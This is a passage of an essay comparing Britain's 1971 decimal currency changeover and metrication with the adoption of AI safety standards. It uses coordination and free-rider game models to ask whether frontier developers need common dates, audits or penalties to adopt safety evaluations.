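# What national standard changeovers teach about adopting AI safety standards

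## What a standard changeover is, and why good standards can fail to spread

A standard changeover is a planned move by many parties from an old standard to a new one. Britain made one on 15 February 1971, when it replaced pounds, shillings and pence with decimal money. Other changeovers have taken far longer than their planners intended. Britain began moving to metric units in the 1960s and still marks its road signs in miles, and the Internet has run two versions of its addressing protocol side by side for more than twenty years. Nothing was technically wrong with the metre or the newer protocol, so the delays must come from what each party stood to gain or lose by moving and what it expected the others to do.

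Planners have a few tools for influencing those expectations. They can announce a common date for everyone to switch. They can set a legal cut-off, after which the old standard becomes unlawful or impossible to use. They can also allow dual running, a period when both standards are in use, which spares people a sudden break but lets them put off the switch. Governments and companies that want AI developers to adopt common safety tests now have to choose among the same tools. Which ones will work depends on the kind of standard and the parties' incentives.

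### Three kinds of standard

Electropedia (2013), the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules or characteristics for repeated use. Economists use the word more loosely. Tassey's *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (1999) also counts standards that no committee ever approved, such as Microsoft's operating system, which became a standard by winning the market. Tassey lists four functions of standards, while Swann's *The Economics of Standardization* (2010), a report for the British government, lists eight. Three categories, which Tassey credits to the economist Paul David, are enough for thinking about changeovers: compatibility standards, measurement standards (David called them reference standards) and standards of minimum quality, which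 include safety.

A compatibility standard specifies how two things work together, such as a plug and a socket, or two computers exchanging messages. A firm making either one can then design the rest of its product as it likes. A firm that ignores the standard makes a product that works with nobody else's, so the firm itself suffers most of the damage.

Measurement standards give people common units for describing and counting things, such as the kilogram, the hertz and the pound of a hundred pence. The pressure to conform is weaker here because people can convert between units. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, imagined a move from counting in tens to counting in twelves. He wished everybody else would change for posterity's sake, but in his own lifetime he would rather keep counting in tens and be out of step. He also distinguished screw threads,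 where the worst position is to be the odd one out, from daylight saving, where the worst outcome is a population split in half, because then nobody knows which time anyone else is keeping. A long period of running two standards side by side causes much the same problem.

A safety or quality standard sets a minimum for a product or process. Tassey's example is motor oil. A carmaker with a new engine specifies the minimum performance its lubricant must meet, and oil companies then compete on price at that minimum or try to exceed it. This works because bad oil would hurt the carmaker, so it has every reason to insist on the standard. When a poor product harms strangers rather than the buyer, no buyer insists, and a firm that skips the standard can sell a product that works with everything else and costs less to make.

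An AI safety standard would belong mostly with the safety and quality standards. It would require a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) to run stated evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), keep the model within stated thresholds or add safeguards, report the results, and let outside auditors check them. Several developers already publish safety frameworks, their own rules for which test results require which safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described a plan for a joint body modelled on the US self-regulator for brokers. The body is meant to test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. People compare the adoption of such a standard to older changeovers because it too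 involves many parties, an upfront cost for each, and a result that depends on what rivals do. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that the proposals AI companies floated in September 2026 depend on mutual collaboration and, to some extent, on regulation. The Year 2000 computer problem is a popular comparison. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, uses the memory of it to think about AI, and a forum post, *Y2K*, presents the repair work as a successful precedent for making AI systems safe.

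### Switching costs, network effects and excess inertia

A party that changes standards bears switching costs, such as buying new equipment, retraining staff and rewriting contracts. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, distinguish these costs from network effects, which arise when adopting something becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. Some network effects are direct, as when each new telephone subscriber is one more person to call. Others work through a market. For example, shops stock more discs when more households own disc players. The equipment, habits and contracts already built around the old standard are its installed base. A newcomer who wants to deal with the people who use the old standard has a reason to adopt it too, even if it is the worse one.

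The effect can be large. Farrell and Klemperer repeat a rule of thumb from Andy Grove of the chip maker Intel that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to win. They also recount that the fax machine dates from 1843 but did not catch on for over a century while incompatible systems competed, until the industry agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s. Fast telephone modems also stalled while two equally good designs competed, and began to sell once an international body issued a third. In American AM stereo, the radio stations feared antitrust law too much to coordinate openly, and the regulator did not take the lead. All these industries lacked a settled standard, meaning a target specified fully enough before the changeover date that people can build and test to it.

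Staying with an old standard is often sensible, since switching breaks compatibility with millions of existing users. Economists therefore reserve the term "excess inertia" for cases where society would be better off overall if it switched, but doesn't. Proven cases are hard to find. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have disputed the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, and Farrell and Klemperer concede that case studies can rarely settle the matter. Society can also switch when it would be better off staying. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that newcomers may rush to a new standard and strand users of the old one, which the paper called "excess momentum".

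The same paper traces excess inertia to changeovers that have to be gradual, because early adopters then bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility. This is one form of the first-mover penalty, the loss a party suffers by switching before its competitors do. British carpet retailers faced another form in the 1970s, when a price per square metre looked higher than a rival's price per square yard.

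Farrell and Saloner later used two animal comparisons for what goes wrong, and Farrell and Klemperer adopt them. Horses tied to one another do not wander far, because none can move alone and standing still is all they can agree on without discussion. Penguins at the edge of the ice want the fish, but the first one into the water is the most likely to meet a predator. Unlike the horses, which lack a shared expectation about where to go, the penguins know exactly where to go, but each would rather another went first.

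### Six firms that all want to switch

A small game illustrates the horses' difficulty with numbers. Six firms each decide whether to adopt a new standard. Adopting costs a firm 6 and earns it 2 for every other firm that adopts. A firm that stays out gets 0. If all five others adopt, an adopter earns 10, pays 6 and is 4 better off. If three others adopt, it breaks even, and if no others do, it loses 6. The game has two stable outcomes: either all six firms adopt or none do. Every firm prefers the first, but no firm can get the group there from the second by acting alone. This is a coordination problem, where each party gains by switching if enough others switch too.

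A firm in this position needs confidence that the others will adopt. If it thinks each will adopt with probability *p*, it expects to gain 10*p* − 6, which is positive once *p* is above 0.6. A believable common date supplies that confidence. When every firm expects the rest to switch on that date, each does best by switching too, and afterwards none wants to go back, because leaving would turn a gain of 4 into 0. The planner needs no inspectors or fines. Schelling observed that communication alone may be enough in such situations, since nobody has a reason to make the wrong choice once everyone expects the right one.

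In 1985, a year before their work on the installed base, Farrell and Saloner asked whether firms like these need any help. They found that identical firms with full information about one another all switch to the better standard if they choose in turn. The proof works backwards from the last firm. Once five firms have adopted, the sixth gains 4 by joining, so it joins. The fifth firm can predict this once four have adopted, so it joins too. By the same reasoning, the first firm can adopt alone because it knows the rest will follow. Farrell and Klemperer consider the argument fairly convincing for two parties but much less so for many. Every firm has to see all the earlier choices, know what the others want and trust each later firm to reason correctly. In experiments, people do not reliably reason through such long chains.

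The result also fails when firms are unsure about one another's preferences, which is how excess inertia arises in the 1985 paper. Two firms may both like the new standard enough to follow but not enough to lead. Neither knows how the other feels, so both wait and the switch never happens. In the six-firm example, suppose that later firms take a single refusal as a sign that the change has failed, and refuse as well. The first firm then needs to be about 83 per cent sure that each successive firm will follow to break even. At 80 per cent, which most managers would think good odds, it should expect a loss.

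Talking helps firms coordinate, but only to a degree. Farrell and Saloner found that nonbinding talk may not solve the problem when firms don't know each other's preferences, and Farrell and Klemperer add that it works poorly when every firm wants a common standard but each wants its own to be chosen. Committees then become contests of endurance. One study in their survey found that the engineers' body that writes Internet standards had longer delays when more commercial interests took part. A large adopter can sometimes break the deadlock, because its move changes the other firms' incentives more than a small firm's would. In the six-firm game, a bloc of four that agreed to move together would break even even if the other two held back, and its move would make adoption clearly profitable for them.

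Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe four ways to reach compatibility: firms adopt independently, negotiate in a standards organisation, follow a leader, or use converters that let the old and new standards work together. National changeovers usually combine these. A committee writes the standard, the government leads, and running both standards in parallel serves the purpose of a converter.

### When everyone must be ready by the same date

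In Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, a firm switches the instant it decides to, but real firms take months or years and may finish early or late. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005), in *Adoption of standards under uncertainty*, modeled this uncertain timing after working at two large technology companies where implementation schedules kept slipping. They had in mind cases such as supply-chain software, which is of little use to a company until its suppliers have installed theirs.

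In their basic model, each firm picks a target date for being ready, and its actual date is the target plus a random delay. From the day it is ready, a firm pays a waiting cost *c* per period. Once the last firm is ready, each firm earns a net benefit *d* per period. Without delays, the firms could coordinate on any date, as in the simple coordination game. Even tiny delays may make adoption impossible, although every firm wants it.

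A firm that moves its target date one day earlier gains *d* if it turns out to be the last to finish, because the whole group starts a day sooner. If another firm is last, the firm waits a day longer and loses *c*. The two effects balance when the firm's chance of being last equals *c*/(*c* + *d*), which Ostrovsky and Schwarz call its support ratio. A firm whose chance is lower than its support ratio wants to move its target later. Exactly one firm finishes last, so the chances across all the firms add up to one. If the support ratios add up to one or more, some firm always wants to aim a little later, then another does, and the only stable outcome is that nobody adopts. If they add up to less than one, and the firms are patient enough, the standard can succeed.

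For two identical firms, the condition requires only that the benefit of a completed changeover exceed the cost of waiting for it. For six identical firms, each support ratio must be under one sixth, so the benefit must be more than five times the waiting cost. Spending money on punctuality does not relax the condition as long as some uncertainty remains.

Most standards are less strict than this and start to bring benefits before everyone has adopted them. Ostrovsky and Schwarz extend the model to such standards, and the extension applies to the six-firm game if the 6 and the 2 are monthly amounts. All six firms aim for the same day, and each is equally likely to finish first, last or anywhere in between. On average, a firm finishes when two and a half others are ready, which brings it 5 a month against a cost of 6. Every firm therefore does better by aiming slightly later than the rest,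 and the plan collapses, even though completing it would bring each firm a net 4 a month. For the plan to hold, the benefit per adopter would have to rise from 2 to more than 2.4. So a believable common date is enough only when firms can meet it, or when something prevents them from being a little late.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest several remedies. The simplest is an enforceable contract with penalties for lateness. Another is to set a date after which even a short delay causes a large loss. A games company that misses Christmas loses the year's best season, so it does not plan to be slightly late. An annual trade show can have a similar effect. A legal cut-off seems able to do the same for a national changeover if people believe the government will keep to it. Visible progress also helps. In the World Wide Web Consortium, which then had more than 500 members, engineers from the interested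 companies write a standard together while working with their own developers to implement it. As a result, a critical mass of adopters exists by the time the final version comes out.

Visibility also reconciles this result with the optimistic one from 1985. When compliance is quick and everyone can see it, firms respond to each other in turn and the good standard wins. But if compliance takes a long time, a firm must commit before it can see what the others have done, and the outcome depends on the support ratios. Planners can influence these ratios too. Equipment that handles both standards lowers *c* by letting a firm get ready early at little cost.

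### Six firms that each want the others to switch

So far every firm has wanted to be part of a completed changeover, but this is often not true of safety standards. Schelling began his paper with ice hockey players who still didn't wear helmets after one of them had suffered a terrible head injury. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he didn't because the others didn't. He added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory.

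A second game with six firms shows a harder version of this problem. Adoption still costs 6, but each firm that adopts now adds 2 to every firm's gains, including its own. The gain might be public trust in an industry that one bad accident would destroy. If all six adopt, each gains 12 and pays 6, for a net gain of 6. A lone holdout gains 10 from the other five and pays nothing. This is a free-rider problem, in which each party gains most if the others bear the cost and it does not.

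| Other firms adopting | Coordination game: adopt | Coordination game: stay out | Free-rider game: adopt | Free-rider game: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

In the free-rider columns, staying out beats adopting by 4 in every row, because a firm's own adoption costs it 6 and returns only 2, whatever the others do. All six firms therefore stay out and get nothing, although each adoption would have been worth 12 to the group. A common date makes no difference, because a firm that is certain the other five will switch on Monday still does better by not switching.

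A penalty above 4 for staying out, or a reward of the same size for adopting, does change the firm's choice. If inspectors catch only half of the holdouts, the penalty must exceed 8, which is why audits matter so much more for this sort of standard than for a plug. Schelling made the related point that a fine requires an outsider to know which firm failed to comply, and a figure for the whole industry does not show that.

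A smaller group can sometimes gain by adopting a standard without the rest. Four adopters would each net 2 while the two holdouts each got 8, so the four would still be better off than if nobody had adopted. Schelling treats the size of the smallest group that can gain this way as a key number in any such problem. But any one of the four could raise its payoff from 2 to 6 by dropping out, so the group needs a binding contract to keep its members in.

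Schelling mainly distinguished choices that hold once people expect them from choices that need coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision, or some way of making each party's choice conditional on everyone else's. Writers on AI disagree about which kind of choice safety standards involve. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes rules for how laboratories should disclose and verify their safety claims, describes a "classic coordination failure" in which a laboratory that alone accepts hostile checking of its results falls behind its competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) instead finds "a classic free-rider problem" among rational, self-interested firms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is closer to the free-rider view, arguing that even a company that wants to cooperate cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards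 without outside enforcement.

The two labels call for different remedies, and the table suggests a way to choose between them. If a developer's five main rivals were all running the full set of evaluations and accepting audits, the developer might gain by joining them. In that case, a firm date and some visible progress might be enough to persuade it. If it could still release sooner and spend less by skipping the tests, no announcement would persuade it to join. *Epistemic Norms* describes both a disadvantage against rivals, which would disappear once they adopted too, and the time needed for documentation and outside checks, which would remain.

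Firms in the second situation can still have reason to support a rule. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a mandate might raise AI companies' expected profits as well as public welfare, by sparing them an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the resulting loss of trust. The six firms would also benefit from a rule, since a guaranteed penalty of 5 for staying out would move each of them from 0 to 6, and none would have to pay it.

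## Decimal currency in Britain, 1966 to 1971

Before 1971 a British pound contained twenty shillings and each shilling contained twelve pence, so people had to add up money in twelves and twenties though they did every other sum in tens. Politicians had long admitted that a decimal system would be easier. In 1854 William Gladstone, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), told campaigners that he could not doubt its advantages, but he wanted evidence that the country was in favour. *Britain's Other D-Day* (Cook, 2020), a thesis on the politics of the reform, describes the next hundred years. A Royal Commission saw "few merits" in the idea in 1859, another failed to agree on a scheme after the First World War, and in 1955 government supporters shouted "object" to stop a backbencher's bill. The evidence Gladstone wanted was hard to get. No shop could go decimal by itself, because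 its customers would have had no decimal coins to pay with, so most people had no reason to think about the matter until a government decided to act.

The push to decimalise came largely from the Commonwealth. India decimalised the rupee in 1957. South Africa, which had used pounds, shillings and pence like Britain, replaced them in February 1961 with the rand, worth ten shillings. Australia and New Zealand were preparing similar changes, and Britain looked likely to become almost the only country with non-decimal money. British scientists and chambers of commerce gathered evidence from more than 700 organisations and concluded in 1960 that only the government could make the decision. In December 1961 the Chancellor, Selwyn Lloyd, announced a committee of inquiry under Lord Halsbury, a scientist and businessman. Lloyd told MPs that the government had already decided to change and that the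 committee would work out how.

The Halsbury committee's six members reported in September 1963. They agreed on almost everything except the main unit of the new currency, on which they split four to two. In February 1964, with an election due that year, the Conservative cabinet put off a decision, officially because the resources were already committed to other projects. The Labour government that followed also waited, as it had a majority of only four and faced a run on the pound. On 1 March 1966 its Chancellor, James Callaghan, announced that Britain would go decimal in February 1971. The Treasury set the exact day, Monday 15 February, in an order made three years ahead (Hansard, 1968).

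### The pound or ten shillings

The Halsbury Committee had considered at least 25 schemes and narrowed them to two. One kept the pound and divided it into 100 new pence. The other fitted the old coins better. It replaced the pound with a unit worth ten shillings, or half a pound, and divided that into 100 cents.

| Old money | In hundredths of a pound | In hundredths of ten shillings |
|---|---|---|
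| Penny | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Sixpence | 2½ | 5 |
| Shilling | 5 | 10 |
| Florin (two shillings) | 10 | 20 |
| Half-crown (two shillings and sixpence) | 12½ | 25 |

A hundredth of a pound was worth 2.4 old pence, too much for the smallest coin, so the pound scheme also needed a new halfpenny. The ten-shilling scheme did not, because a hundredth of ten shillings was worth only 1.2 old pence. Shopkeepers cared about this because they dealt mostly in small sums. One MP, in Hansard (1967), cited research finding that 90 per cent of goods selling for under £10 were priced in shillings and pence. Retailers and the Consumer Council campaigned together for the ten-shilling unit, ten newspapers backed it in their editorials, and the Trades Union Congress asked Callaghan to reconsider. The employers' federation reported that industry placed the government's pound scheme "a bad last" of three, according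 to a speech in Hansard's *Decimal Currency Bill*.

The Bank of England argued most strongly for keeping the pound. It warned Halsbury that foreign traders might lose confidence in sterling, which then accounted for a third of the world's financial transactions (Mark Stocker and Andy Cook, History Today). By March 1967, when MPs debated the bill, Callaghan was relying less on that argument. He told them that a familiar pound would help people through the change, that a larger unit would suit a richer country, and that firms could convert their accounts and most of their cash registers more cheaply (Hansard, 1967).

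Both sides had some evidence about shoppers. Halsbury's committee had run mock shops, with students behind the counter and housewives as customers. With daily half-hour sessions, the group using the ten-shilling unit took five days to become as competent as it had been in the old money, and the group using the pound took eight. Callaghan inferred that any extra difficulty would last a few weeks. Iain Macleod, his Conservative opposite number, pointed out that the committee, in its own summary of the research, expected the gap between the two systems to narrow but never quite close. Another MP reported that the researcher herself had written to the *Financial Times* that morning to object to Callaghan's reading. A Consumer Council survey found that 61 per cent were willing to accept the ten-shilling system and 51 per cent the pound. Labour instructed its MPs to support the bill, the Conservatives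 allowed a free vote, and the pound won by 261 to 169.

The changeover supported Callaghan's position more than the retailers'. Australia chose the ten-shilling unit and set its transition to end after about eighteen months, six months early. Britain, with the supposedly harder system, took less than seven months. The two countries differed in too many other ways for this to prove that the pound was the better unit, but Britain changed over quickly even though many users thought the pound was second-best. The vote also settled the standard nearly four years before the changeover date, so makers of cash registers could design for one system and the Mint could start making the coins.

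### Five years of preparation

Some MPs thought five years was a ludicrously long time to prepare. Callaghan replied that, within reason, longer preparation could shorten the period of dual running. In December 1966 he set up a Decimal Currency Board under Lord Fiske, and an Act of 1967 gave it legal functions. The Board was to study the transition, advise businesses and the public, promote the conversion of machines, carry out surveys and hear requests for compensation. It had about fifty staff and no general power to tell businesses when or how to convert. Cook quotes the official history of 1973, in which Noel Moore, the Board's secretary, wrote that its involvement "must be strictly limited" and that the organisations affected were responsible for making the changeover succeed.

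The Board approached businesses first. In 1969 it commissioned a colour film for shopkeepers, *All Change*. Three halves of bitter cost twenty-one new pence in the film, according to National Records of Scotland's *D Day 1971 All Change* (2018). The Board waited until the last few weeks to address the general public because it saw no point in stirring up interest in an event years away. The BBC then ran a series of five-minute programmes, and ITV showed a short drama in which a boy teaches his grandmother about the new money. The Board also printed a guide for every household, but a postal strike delayed deliveries. A week before the change, the *Daily Mail* reported that millions of copies had not arrived, though Stocker and Cook put the number that reached homes in time at 15 million.

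By Decimal Day in February 1971, people had been using decimal coins for almost three years. In April 1968 the Royal Mint had issued a 5p coin with the same size, metal and value as a shilling, and a 10p coin that matched the florin in the same way. Shoppers spent them as shillings and florins, and nobody needed to understand the new system to accept them. Slot machines that took shillings also took 5p coins.

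The 50p coin, introduced in October 1969 to replace the ten-shilling note, was less well received at first because people confused it with the 10p. In the Board's surveys, 72 per cent disliked it that November, but by the following March a small majority was in favour. The government meanwhile withdrew the old halfpenny, the half-crown and the ten-shilling note. Only the new halfpenny, penny and twopenny piece remained to be introduced on Decimal Day.

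Business machines took more work to convert. Noel Cox, who worked in computing at the South Wales Electricity Board, recalls in *Decimalisation in 1971* that computers of the time often stored sums as old pence, so that £5 11s 6d was 1,338. Programmers had to divide every stored amount by 2.4, rebalance the ledgers, redesign the forms and run the new programs alongside the old ones to check that they agreed. Owners of cash registers depended on a limited number of suppliers, and the trade paper *Commercial Motor* warned its readers in October 1970 that the longer they waited, the less likely a supplier was to have time for them. Ministers allowed dual running because they had never expected every machine to be ready, as one of them explained in Hansard (1970).

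Banks, however, did not run both currencies at once. The Treasury minister Dick Taverne told MPs that banks could not practicably do so and would have to open on Decimal Day in the new currency only (Hansard, 1969). To prepare, they closed at 3.30 pm on Wednesday 10 February and reopened at 10 am on Monday. In between, staff cleared the remaining cheques in old money and converted accounts and machines. According to NatWest Group's history, NatWest ordered 740 million new coins for its branches and sent 3,500 staff on a two-and-a-half-day course. At the Royal Bank of Scotland, programmers put in the equivalent of ten years' work, and central computers then spared 6,300 branch workers an estimated two weeks of overtime.

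In January a minister told Parliament that the Board's surveys showed preparations "well in hand", according to Hansard (1971). Reporters who asked the public were less confident, and on 9 February the *Guardian* found little sign that the education campaign had had any effect. Fiske nevertheless predicted that Decimal Day would be "the non-event of 1971".

### Decimal Day and the end of dual running

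Fiske was right. On 15 February a shopper might find one shop still pricing in shillings and the next in new pence, but the early coins and the sixpence made this manageable. The sixpence was worth exactly 2½p, so anyone who paid in multiples of sixpence could get exact change in either currency.

Shops had an official table for converting prices to roughly the nearest new halfpenny. Seven old pence, for instance, was worth 2.92 new pence (7 divided by 2.4), and the table made it 3p, so the shopper lost about a twelfth of a new penny. Of the amounts from 1d to 11d, five went up, five went down, and 6d converted exactly. If a shop sold equal numbers of items at each of those prices, the gains and losses would cancel out. The government recommended the table but did not make it compulsory, because Taverne thought it impossible to police every price in the country.

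Within six weeks, 99 per cent of businesses had converted, according to a Board survey cited in *Decimalisation v metrication*, a comparison of the two reforms by the UK Metric Association, a campaign group. In July the government laid an order before Parliament to end the transition on 31 August (Hansard, 1971). The old penny and threepenny piece ceased to be legal tender on that date, and the Board closed a month later.

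Dual running had therefore lasted six and a half months. Historians give different figures for how far ahead of schedule it ended. Cook's thesis has "twelve months" in one place and "almost eighteen months" in another, and the *History Today* article has eighteen. Taverne's speech of January 1969 supports the twelve-month figure, because he gave MPs an upper estimate of eighteen months for the transition. That would have run to August 1972, so the transition finished about a year early. The larger figure fits an older expectation of two years, which an MP mentioned in the 1967 debate.

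### Who paid

The state paid for the coins and the publicity, and businesses paid for their own machines. Callaghan first estimated the total cost at as much as £120 million, according to a BBC account that the Macau Daily Times reprinted. Firms could set new equipment against tax but could not expect general compensation. The 1967 Act did let the Board consider special cases, and about sixty organisations applied, including the vending-machine operators. The Board concluded that it could not devise a scheme fair to those left out, and in 1969 the government asked Parliament to remove the provision.

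Terence Higgins, for the Conservatives, said that Parliament had accepted the pound on the assurance that hard cases would get a hearing. Other MPs spoke up for small shops, for which a cash register might be the largest purchase in twenty years. Taverne replied that the government had never promised any payments, and that an open offer would encourage owners to delay converting in the hope of being paid. Australia's government, by contrast, helped the owners of many cash registers, adding machines and other equipment to convert them (Australian Bureau of Statistics, *Year Book Australia, 1965*, 1965). Britain's experience suggests that a quick changeover did not require compensation, but British shopkeepers had no practical way to refuse the expense.

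The vending trade did win a reprieve for the sixpence, which its machines relied on heavily. Britain had about 1.85 billion sixpences in circulation. The Board wanted to withdraw the coin because 2½p fitted badly with the other decimal values. MPs from both parties defended it, partly as a substitute for compensation, and in April 1970 the government agreed to keep it for at least two years after Decimal Day. It lasted until 1980. Keeping it did not noticeably slow the changeover, since the sixpence worked in both systems.

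### The complaint that prices rose

Many people expected shops to use the change as cover for raising prices. *Britain's Currency Change*, a New Zealand newspaper report from March 1970 held by Papers Past, cites a survey in which three-quarters of consumers thought so. The Archive of Market and Social Research describes a poll from October 1973, after the changeover, in which 52 per cent still blamed decimalisation for rising prices, almost as many as blamed global inflation.

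Hansard (1971) records that the official retail price index rose by 3.7 per cent between 16 February and 18 May 1971, but the index includes price rises from every cause. Before the change, Halsbury's committee had estimated that decimalisation would probably add about two old pence in the pound, or 0.8 per cent, to prices. Its worst case, in which every trader rounded up, was about one and a half points on the index, less than half of the rise in those three months. Ministers admitted in March 1971 that they could not isolate the effect of decimalisation. The Board's final report concluded that the changeover had not put up prices, and Hansard (1976) records a minister saying that no later evidence had shown otherwise.

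The Board was judging its own work, and a small effect would be hard to find in a price index that was already rising. Some individual prices did rise, as the table required. The evidence does not support the belief, common in 1973, that decimalisation was one of the main causes of inflation. But that belief made people wary of the next reform, metrication, which 69 per cent expected in 1974 to raise prices.

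### Why the old money disappeared

The government controlled the supply of coins, though it could not make shopkeepers like the new pence and did not try to control how each business converted. Only the Royal Mint could make coins, which wear out, get lost and pass regularly through banks. After Decimal Day, shops paid old pennies into the bank with the rest of their takings. The banks took them out of circulation and issued new coins in their place, although customers could still ask for old ones for a while.

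The law phased out the old currency in two stages. The cut-off for cheques and bank accounts was Decimal Day, with a few days' grace for people who forgot. The cut-off for cash was 31 August, when hardly anyone still depended on the old coins. Taverne had predicted that the first stage would speed up the second. A company that kept its books in shillings would have to convert the figures every time it dealt with its bank, so it had good reason to switch soon after the banks did.

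This made decimalisation easier than the coordination game with six firms, where a firm lost nothing by staying out. A British shop that stayed with the old money found it harder each week to get change and deal with its bank, even if the shop next door was also holding out. It also could not gain by leaving the cost of conversion to others, because its own till would soon be useless. Metrication, which Britain had announced a year before decimalisation, had no equivalent of the Mint. Shopkeepers could keep weighing in pounds and ounces on their old scales for as long as the law allowed.

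## Metrication in Britain, Australia and North America

Between 1965 and 1975 most of the countries that still measured in feet, pounds and gallons began moving to metric units. Britain went first, and South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United States followed. Nearly all of them set up a national board, divided the economy into sectors and asked a committee in each sector to draw up a timetable. By 1981 Australia was more than 90 per cent metric, Britain had stopped about two-thirds of the way, and the United States had hardly started.

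Trade was the main reason for changing. The Department of Trade and Industry's *White Paper on Metrication* (1972) reports that more than 80 per cent of British exports went to countries that were metric or soon would be. An exporter that kept imperial sizes for its home customers had to make a second, metric version of each product.

The work depends on the kind of conversion. *Metric Conversion* (1994), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, distinguishes soft conversion from hard. In a soft conversion only the stated measurement changes, as when a one-pound jar of jam is relabelled as 454 grams. In a hard conversion the product changes size, perhaps to a 500-gram jar, and the maker needs new equipment and, for a time, two sets of stock.

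In its final report, Britain's Metrication Board (1980) compared the progress of several countries:

| Country | Board set up | Target | Position at the end of 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1969 | Most of industry by the end of 1975 | Packaged food and much of industry metric; loose food and road signs not |
| New Zealand | 1969 | Substantially complete by the end of 1976 | Virtually complete |
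| Australia | 1970 | Effectively complete in ten years | Virtually complete |
| Canada | 1971 | Everyday transactions by the end of 1980 | About 55 per cent complete |
| United States | 1978 | None | Some industries changing by choice |

### Britain's advisory board

British industry asked to go metric. In 1965 the Federation of British Industries, the main employers' body, told the government that a large majority of its members wanted the change. The government agreed, hoped that most of industry would finish by 1975, and later set up the Metrication Board to coordinate the work. The Board could advise and inform but could not compel anyone, and its terms of reference did not allow it to campaign for the metric system. Ministers did not campaign for it either, and the Board complained at the end that "no one made a sustained argument for metrication".

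Lord Ritchie-Calder, the Metrication Board's first chairman, compared the Board to a railway marshalling yard in a House of Lords debate in early 1980 (Hansard, *Metrication Government Policy*). The Board could put the wagons in order, but only the government could change the signals, and it was slow to do so. He had taken the job on the understanding that ministers would use legal orders to clear obstacles.

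Governments also gave up two tools they controlled directly, one of which was road signs. A plan to switch speed limits to kilometres per hour in 1973 would have made every driver use metric units, but the Conservatives dropped it in December 1970, after winning that year's election, and set no new date (Cohen, *The UK's metric conversion*, 2021). Another campaigners' account, Metric Views' *The white heat cools* (2015), puts the estimated cost of the signs at only £2 million.

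The other tool was public purchasing. In the 1972 White Paper, ministers promised not to use it to hurry suppliers, and announced that "There will be no 'M-Day'" for metrication. But Clarke (1975) found that in construction, central and local government had already provided the greatest single force for change in the early years by specifying metric units for their own buildings. Makers of building materials then announced programmes to have metric supplies generally available between 1970 and 1972.

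Engineering did worse. In July 1968 the British Standards Institution, which writes the country's technical standards, published a programme that aimed for 75 per cent metric production by the end of 1975. The industry reached 25 per cent in 1971, fell well short of the target in 1975 and had still not met it in 1979. Early replies to a survey of more than 800 firms suggested that over half of production was still imperial, but at about the same time a minister told the Lords that engineering was over half metric, so the true figure was uncertain even then.

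Firms told the Board they could not move much faster than their customers and suppliers. A company whose customers were split between the two systems had to stock both kinds of bolt, and makers and stockists of fasteners had an estimated £40 million tied up in stocking both. Small firms accepted the change was inevitable but saw little reason to hurry. Those that had already changed reported no major technical problems, and none wanted to go back. A committee of managers, unions and officials had warned in 1968 that manufacturing could convert cheaply only if the rest of the economy converted with it.

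Engineering therefore had a coordination problem even with a settled standard and a target date, because a firm that expected its customers to convert late did better by converting late too. The early survey replies suggested that firms could recover the capital cost of converting in less than two years, so the delay looks like a real loss, though the figures were preliminary and self-reported.

### Carpet at £5.98 a square metre

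Shops had a harder problem, which was acute in the carpet trade. A square metre is 1.196 square yards, so carpet at £5.00 a square yard costs £5.98 a square metre. Carpet for a floor of 20 square metres costs £119.60 either way, but a shopper who sees £5.98 in one window and £5.00 in the next is likely to try the second shop first. To advertise £5.00 a square metre, the metric shop would have to cut its price by 16 per cent, to the equivalent of £4.18 a square yard.

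Fabric and carpet retailers began a voluntary change in February 1975. Baroness White, who was deputy chairman of the Board in the 1970s, told the Lords that the trade had prepared carefully, fixing a date and training shop staff. Almost all the big chains and department stores took part, but one or two notable firms did not, and some smaller shops hesitated. The economy was in a squeeze, and the shops that still sold by the square yard looked cheaper. Some metric shops said they were losing sales, and either went back to square yards or showed both prices.

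Neither White nor the Board gave sales figures, and a weak economy would have hurt carpet sales whichever unit shops used. But the same carpet has a higher price per square metre than per square yard, and retailers acted on that difference.

Carpet shops had a common date for switching to metric pricing, and most of the large firms kept to it. That might have been enough if every shop had wanted to match its rivals, but a shop that kept pricing by the square yard gained when its rivals switched. Its £5.00 a square yard looked cheaper the more often shoppers saw the equivalent price of £5.98 a square metre elsewhere. This made the carpet trade like the free-rider game, in which a firm does best by staying out while the others join. White pointed out that there was no official date to fall back on if the voluntary effort lost momentum.

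The same arithmetic helps to explain which other goods changed easily. The price gap is much wider for loose food than for carpet, since a kilogram is 2.2 pounds and apples at 20p a pound become 44p a kilogram. It is narrower for dress fabric, which shops sell by length, because a metre costs only 9 per cent more than a yard. Dress fabrics went metric without much trouble, which White credited to the designers of paper patterns. They had switched early, so people making clothes at home came into shops wanting metres.

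Switching petrol to metric units, by contrast, lowered the number on the sign, because a litre is less than a quarter of a gallon. By 1979 many pumps could not handle the price of a gallon, so garages were setting them to half the price, which confused motorists and staff. Converting a pump to litres generally cost less than converting it to handle prices above £2 a gallon. The garages' and oil companies' associations recommended that their members sell only in litres by the end of 1982, though no law required it.

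### The orders that ministers withdrew

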